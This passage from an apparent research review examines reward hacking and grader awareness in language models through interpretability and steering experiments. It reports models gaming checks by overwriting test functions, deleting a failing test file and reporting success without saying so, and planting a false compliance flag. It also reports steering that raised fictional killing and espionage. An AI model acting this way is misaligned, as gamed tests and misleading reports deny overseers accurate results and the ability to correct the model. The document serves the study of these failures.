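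They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. At the point where the model would begin its extra verse, the probability of the verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the unmodified model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features lowered these rates to 6% and 0%. The researchers could therefore identify a concept of reward-model bias that was active before these behaviors began, and reduce the behaviors by suppressing it and related features.

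Chocolate was one of the biases the model had practiced. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The strongest paths to that answer ran through ordinary cooking features and bypassed the reward-model features, which suggests that training had built a local heuristic for choosing chocolate. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a reward-targeting computation also contributed, and its weaker influence was enough to change the answer.

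Sheshadri and colleagues reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B. Training it with DPO, on pairs of better and worse answers, increased exploitation of both the trained biases and those held out of training. Supervised finetuning on the better answers alone increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. They suspect that the training data still contained answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating these answers would teach the model not to exploit that bias, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and usually neither answer in a pair would exploit the held-out bias.

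They also found a feature in a standard autoencoder, which had not been trained on the invented documents, that was active where the model exploited quite different biases, including needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It was also active on descriptions of the Oxford study. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so calling it a concept of reward models would be an overstatement. Its activity has also only been shown to correlate with the exploits.

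### What natural language autoencoders added

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could explain the Haiku model's behavior without seeing the model's training data. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, in some runs, use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on generic text.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder succeeded in some runs even without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that labelled this behavior as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

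The verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the audited model, so they had already been trained on the invented documents. Their descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who read only the later layer might have concluded that the model had only a set of biases.

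To count as a success, an agent's report had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviors exploited documented errors in reward models. It did not have to show that this knowledge caused the behaviors, such as adding chocolate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test causation in a different setting, a version of the odd-or-even task described earlier. A formula in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn reward, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the end of the formula included the idea that even numbers are rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at that token.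 The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

This comes close to meeting the full standard, because the edit targeted what the model represented about reward, well before it chose a number. But the effect is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behavior did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. The reward was also written in the prompt, so the experiment shows a model using a reward it has just read about, not an exploit it learned in training.

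### Test rewriting that emerges during training

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied exploits that no one had demonstrated to the model. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. Neither model had earlier reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. An answer earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

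Training went through three phases in both models, and in all five random seeds for each. For about the first 10 steps, many answers included a new `run_tests()` with made-up checks, which the model's own solution usually failed. From then until about step 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions but rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the test function, this time with one that only printed a success message, and such answers soon dominated.

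Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking", but the code they reproduce could also come from an ordinary habit of writing a few checks below a solution. One early example has three plausible assertions followed by a line printing that all tests passed. The later exploit is the same code without the assertions. Reward could have reinforced that shorter version without the model reasoning about the grader.

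The models' return to hacking depended on how much reward they got from solving problems honestly. Given easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the exploit appeared sooner in both models under tighter limits.

To study the models' internals, they wrote 80 pairs of contrasting sentences, none about coding, for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. They used 60 pairs to compute a direction for each concept and the other 20 to test it. Every direction classified all 20 correctly. The directions also hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the original and trained models.

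The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. Its average score stayed level when the models could not overwrite the tests and rose along with the hacking rate when they could. A randomly chosen hack had a 97% chance of scoring higher on this direction than a randomly chosen answer without a hack. For unrelated directions such as verbosity and formality, the figure was 51% to 57%, near the 50% expected by chance. The deception score rose only modestly. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi and stayed almost flat in Llama.

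### Whether the ranking favors a heuristic

Wu and Tang read this ranking as a sign that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, with little strategizing about an evaluator. That would favor a local heuristic over a reward-targeting computation, but their sentence pairs make the inference doubtful. In one pair for the shortcut concept, the first speaker notes that an evaluator checks for certain keywords and decides to include them whatever the content. The second notes the same check and decides to write something genuinely safe. Both sentences mention the evaluator, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the idea of being evaluated. It leaves the decision to satisfy a measure without doing the work, which is close to the definition of a reward-targeting computation.

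The speakers in the evaluation-awareness pairs feel that they are being observed or that someone is testing their values, and they behave accordingly. A model could know exactly what a test script accepts without having either feeling.

A concept can also cause exploits without being more active when they occur. The reward-model feature in the Haiku model was active on every chat prompt, so its activity would do little to distinguish exploits from other answers, yet suppressing it stopped many exploits. Similarly, if Phi and Llama represented the grader on every coding problem, that representation could be necessary for the exploit without growing stronger as hacking spread.

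It is also unclear when the shortcut score is measured. Wu and Tang say that, in the part of the method that penalizes hacks, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and a score taken at that token would be identical for all of them. If the score came from the answers instead, it may partly reflect test-rewriting code that the model had already written.

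Their interventions were causal, but they answer a question about training outcomes. In one, they removed the positive part of the shortcut direction whenever the model generated answers during training. In another, called Advantage Modification, they lowered the reward of any answer whose shortcut score z, measured in standard deviations, was above its group's average:

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) \quad \text{for } z > 0$$

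σ is the logistic function, which exceeds one half for every positive z. At their setting of α = 2, the new reward is therefore always negative. A successful exploit one standard deviation above average drops from 3.5 to −1.62. At α = 1 it would still earn 0.94, more than honest code that compiles and fails, which may be why hacking in Phi stayed at 84% with the weaker penalty.

| Training condition | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B |
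|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score, as above | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The penalties worked because they removed the reward advantage of detected hacks. A judge that read only the text did nearly as well, so the penalties' success isn't evidence that the shortcut concept produced the hacks. Removing the concept's direction tests its causal role more directly, and this had a moderate effect. Wu and Tang did not report removing the other two directions or an irrelevant one, so we can't rank the three concepts as causes from this experiment.

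*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* provides somewhat better evidence that grader-related concepts play a role. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct against an incomplete test suite that the model could cheat in three ways. At each checkpoint, they showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the evaluator would accept it, and how. They built a direction for each judgment from the activations just before the model's replies. Removing all three directions reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random or shuffled-label directions did. Coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

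Those activations came from questions about the evaluator. They show that the model could represent what the evaluator accepts, but not that it did so while writing an exploit. The removal also covered an honest assessment of correctness along with the two evaluator-related concepts. It reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the tests, while ordinary failures rose. The paper therefore claims only that the directions affect how the model responds to evaluators in general.

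### Planted objectives and the history of an exploit

The Haiku model's concept was unusually unified because its training documents gave dozens of unrelated behaviors a common name and explanation before any of them earned reward. In the Llama replication, whose procedure is public, Sheshadri and colleagues generated many of the training answers by instructing the model to maximize its reward-model score and starting its private plan with a statement of that goal. They then deleted the plan and trained on the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning includes no such instruction, so a model that discovers one exploit at a time might end up with separate habits, or with a concept of graders spread over many features that no single direction captures.

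The training recipe affects the measurements too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models that each used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions. The original models had learned their rules through supervised finetuning and had lost some of their general ability to converse. Retraining with DPO restored much of that ability, and one simple method of reading activations improved most at revealing the rule where the ability recovered most. So a tool's success or failure on a planted behavior may partly reflect side effects of the training that planted it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviors help with natural ones.

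Even a complete demonstration of routing in the trained model doesn't establish that routing occurred during the first exploits, because the concept may have gained its influence later, as in the single-update example.

The Qwen experiments show that a model can retain the concept of an exploit while almost never exploiting its reward. Once the model was hacking in about 40% of its answers, the researchers switched to a reward that only real solutions could earn. Hacking fell to 3%, but on direct questions the model still recognized exploits, and explained why they would pass, about as often as before. When the researchers brought back the exploitable tests 80 steps later, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model may have kept this knowledge partly because predicting what a test will check is also useful for honest programming, so correct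 rewards can sustain it.

Answering the question about credit requires removing the concept while the model learns the exploit. Wu and Tang came closest to that experiment by removing the shortcut direction during training, and both models still learned to hack in more than half of their answers. Most of the learning evidently did not need that direction in the layers where they suppressed it, although the models may have represented the same idea in another way.

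## Representations of graders inside production models

Researchers trained the Haiku, Phi and Llama models to study exploits they already expected. A commercial model learns from many kinds of tasks and graders, and nobody deliberately teaches it a concept of the grader. Anthropic has looked for such a concept and reported its findings in four system cards published between April and July 2026.

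These are a developer's reports on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the models' weights and training environments. Claude models also did much of the judging, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, points out that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

### Thinking about a grader without writing about it

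During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, received a task with instructions not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable called `No_macro_used`, set it to true and never used it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that nothing the model wrote mentioned grading. But a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into words, described the variable as a compliance marker for potential checkers and possibly a way to avoid detection.

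In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions for about 10% of the model's tokens referred to a grader, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. The model had good reason to expect a grade, because the prompt had mentioned that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass.

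Anthropic did not test whether these representations affected the model's behavior. A model that habitually declares its compliance could write the false marker without representing a reader, even though the marker seems pointless unless someone will read it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case in which the prompt did not mention grading. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that several policy rules applied to one receipt, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions of the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

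Anthropic divides grader awareness into two kinds. Awareness is *nominal* if the model only represents that a grader exists or that its work will be graded. It is *exploitative* if the model also considers how the grader will interpret its actions and chooses them accordingly. The classification is based on the content of the autoencoder's descriptions, so it doesn't show whether either kind affects the model's output.

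### How common grader awareness is

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning, generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode, and had a Claude model judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. About 5% of episodes showed grader awareness that the prompt had not suggested and the model had not written about. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of episodes, but that figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so we can't conclude that one in ten of the unprompted cases was exploitative.

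Anthropic warns that sampling so few tokens may make the 5% too low. If a grader-related description would appear at a proportion q of an episode's tokens, the chance of finding at least one in 50 independent samples is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

When q is 10%, as with the deleted test file, this chance is 99.5%, but when q is 0.1%, it is 4.9%. Small errors could also make the figure too high. If one description in 1,000 were wrongly flagged as grader-related, and one flag were enough to count an episode, 4.9% of episodes would seem grader-aware even if none were. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the awareness is not simply an artifact of the autoencoder, but it does not trust this method to give precise rates.

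The most detailed analysis is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers studied coding environments used to train another version of the model, and they warn that the final version could behave quite differently. They sorted the environments by risk of *grader hacking*, which they define as exploiting a judge model to get a higher reward. They again took 50 tokens per episode, but this time a Claude model also checked the flagged descriptions against the transcript and a summary of the environment.

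Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost exclusively there. Anthropic's written account gives no percentages. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk environments showed hidden grader awareness and 6% showed exploitative awareness. These figures are second-hand and are not comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, which is an average over all kinds of training episodes.

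The researchers checked the autoencoder's results with probes built from pairs of short prompts, such as one in which the Assistant is writing code and another which adds that a judge model will grade its style. The probes gave higher readings in the high-risk environments and, within those, on the transcripts that the autoencoder had identified as grader-aware. This agreement offers only some reassurance, because when Anthropic used both methods to measure evaluation awareness in the same model, the results correlated only weakly across transcripts.

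The researchers found no sparse autoencoder feature for the grader in either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although a feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active when Mythos Preview deleted the test file. They suggest that the autoencoders may not have learned a grader feature, or that their method of interpreting features may have missed it, because grader awareness combines several simpler ideas.

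Grader awareness also increased during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist. It flagged more episodes as training went on, though always far fewer than the autoencoder did. Højmark and colleagues also measured growing sensitivity to graders in o3.

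Reward could explain the increase, because if a representation of the grader already helps produce rewarded outputs, backpropagation strengthens the processing that activates it. But a model that became better at recognizing its training environments would show the same increase, even if no reward depended on that recognition.

| Model and date of card | What Anthropic examined | What it found | Causal test of grader awareness |
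|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Two training transcripts | Unwritten reasoning about graders during rule-breaking | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Tens of thousands of training episodes | About 5% unprompted and unwritten; 0.5% exploitative | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding environments at high and low risk of grader hacking | More common in high-risk environments; increases during training | Steering against it |
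| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Mostly transcripts that monitors had flagged as concerning | A recurring theme, with no rate given | None reported |

### Suppressing the representation

In its analysis of Mythos 5, Anthropic built three steering vectors to test whether grader awareness affects behavior. Each came from comparing the model's activations at the final colon of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations at the end of a longer prompt. The first longer prompt added that this was a training environment and that the Assistant would be graded. The second added that the Assistant was exploiting its judge model, and the third that it was using "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". As a control, Anthropic built a vector from two sentences about a train, one saying that it arrived at the station and the other that it left.

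They then steered the model away from grader awareness at every layer, at a strength that barely affected output quality. Stronger steering can give misleading results. In a test of whether Opus 4.8 knew it was being evaluated, Anthropic used a strength that noticeably degraded the output, and even unrelated control vectors increased misaligned behavior.

When writing to users in the high-risk environments, the model often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and said it had followed the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common. It also lowered the reward the model received for its behavior, and the vector that targeted grader exploitation most specifically lowered it the most.

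The effects were mostly on style. The content of the model's solutions and its approach to implementing them stayed largely the same, although the researchers did not quantify this. They also doubt that the habits are desirable.

Subtracting the vectors may have removed more than grader awareness. The most specific vector presumably came from the prompt about exploiting a judge through style, so subtracting it might suppress that style directly, even if the style doesn't normally result from the model expecting a grade. The vector from the first prompt avoids this problem but combines the expectation of a grade with recognition of a training environment. A control prompt about trains can't separate the two. A better control would compare ordinary coding with coding in a training environment where nobody grades the result.

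### Making training look like ordinary use

If the three habits depend on grader awareness, they should weaken when the model does not expect to be graded. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of people using the model for coding inside the company. But these transcripts differ from training in many other ways, so the researchers also made some of the training prompts look more like ordinary use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software through which people normally use the model.

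The edits made the three habits less common and lowered the training reward, but they reduced grader awareness only modestly. Other features of the training prompts therefore seem to encourage the habits too. For example, the model might have learned to declare its compliance whenever it sees an unnaturally detailed list of requirements. That would be a local heuristic, even if it originally earned reward because of a judge's preferences.

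### How the credit might be shared

Together, the two experiments suggest that training reinforced both a representation of the grader and responses to other cues. Steering against the representation lowered the reward, so it was apparently helping the model score better in those environments, and further updates would tend to strengthen it. But the edited prompts weakened the same habits while leaving most of the awareness in place, so training probably reinforced other things too.

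The results don't show how large each share is, because the effects of removing grader awareness and the other cues separately need not add up to the effect of removing both. In the earlier example, two computations each added 6 to an exploit's logit, and removing one had little effect. If grader awareness and the other cues each add only 3, removing either lowers the habit's probability by 61 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by only 86.

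The steering also took place after the model had learned the habits, so it doesn't show whether they depended on grader awareness from the start. Steering successive checkpoints the same way could show when that dependence began.

The three habits are also much milder than writing a lookup table to pass tests. A judge might reward the model for saying it followed instructions even if that is true and the code is good. Evidence that grader awareness affects such statements therefore doesn't show that this awareness causes the model to hard-code answers.

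A model that represents a grader's weaknesses does not always exploit them. Anthropic found 16 transcripts from evaluations of cybersecurity and AI research in which Opus 5 identified a way to score higher but rejected it as a hack, as gaming the evaluation, or as meaningless given the purpose of the task. Training must therefore also have preserved or strengthened something that can outweigh the chance to score higher, though the model may have expected a reviewer to object to the exploit.

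Anthropic worried that good behavior might depend on grader awareness and so fail to carry over to ordinary use. The steering results and the low awareness in internal use somewhat support this concern, at least for style. Anthropic also worried that grader awareness might teach the model a general tendency to satisfy the criteria for success in ways that violate the spirit of a task. The researchers did not test this directly, which they say could be done by steering the model toward grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behavior. They argue that their alignment evaluations would probably have revealed such a tendency, unless the evaluations were unrepresentative or the model recognized them as tests.

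### Steering toward automated grading

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), an independent research update, describes a related experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they said a script would verify the answer or a human would evaluate it. They took the difference in the model's activations at the end of each pair of prompts, averaged these differences, and added the resulting vector at one layer while the model ran.

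In two tests of agents, steering toward the automated grader made the model more willing to kill a fictional character and to commit corporate espionage. In text adventure games, it sought more power and caused more physical harm, but it deceived and manipulated other characters less. It also gave more false answers to factual questions. Sometimes it identified the correct answer in its reasoning but decided the question looked like trivia, where a common misconception might be the expected answer. A model trying to guess what an answer key contains might behave this way.

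Other results don't fit a simple increase in reward-seeking. In a chess task where the model could cheat against a very strong opponent, steering toward the automated grader made it think more about cheating but not cheat more. The same steering slightly improved its behavior in a blackmail test. On *ImpossibleBench*, where the tests contradict the written task, the model cheated more when steered toward a *human* grader. It often explained at length that the user had asked it to pass all the tests and that this was the only way. The researchers suspect that the model expected the user to read the explanation and therefore considered the exploit harmless. These results are early, and the researchers are unsure how to interpret them.

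The paper suggests that the vector might either give the model information about what will earn reward or change the model's personality more broadly. It favors the second explanation, because there is no obvious reason an automatic grader would reward murder in the agent scenario. A reader proposes a third explanation, that the model treats automatically graded tasks as games without real consequences. Telling the model that an automatically graded task will affect real people would help to test this.

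In the comments on the post, another reader separated two factors that the original prompts had combined: who grades an answer and what the grader checks. In 48 tasks, the grader was either a machine or a human, and either compared the answer with a reference answer or rated its overall quality. The original vector was similar both to the difference between machine and human graders (cosine similarity 0.66) and to the difference between checking correctness and rating quality (0.76). Its similarity to the effect of merely mentioning grading was close to zero. The experiment therefore concerns what kind of grader the model expects, which is not quite the test of grader awareness that Anthropic proposed.

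The reader then removed the overlap between the two differences and steered with each part separately. The table shows the results of steering gently toward the human or quality end and toward the automated or correctness end. The reward-hacking gap comes from *School of Reward Hacks*, which pairs tasks with instructions about how the model's answers will be scored.

| Steering vector | Murder rate | Reward-hacking gap |
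|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 54% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Only who grades | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Only what the grader checks | 56% → 78% | 18 → 15 |
| Random vector | 66% → 72% | 18 → 17 |

The change in reward hacking came from who was grading, while the change in the murder rate came from what the grader checked. Even a seemingly simple concept of an automated grader can therefore combine parts that affect different behaviors. The murder results are less reliable, because at three times this strength, even the random vector greatly changed behavior in the agent tests. For example, the model leaked confidential information 94% of the time with the random vector applied in one direction and 48% of the time in the other.

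The discussion ends in disagreement about what training reinforced. One reader asks whether the model clearly considers what the grader will reward or has just acquired "a bag of misaligned heuristics". The research team thinks heuristics are more likely, because Qwen rarely reasons explicitly about a grader. The reader replies that more capable models often do, and cites experiments by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that such reasoning matters.

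The reader also proposes an experiment that uses written reasoning a model produced while its internal grader awareness was high. Researchers would choose passages that never mention a grader and insert them after a rewritten prompt that does not trigger the awareness. If the model still showed the misaligned behavior, heuristics already in the written reasoning could produce it without the model internally representing a grader at that point.
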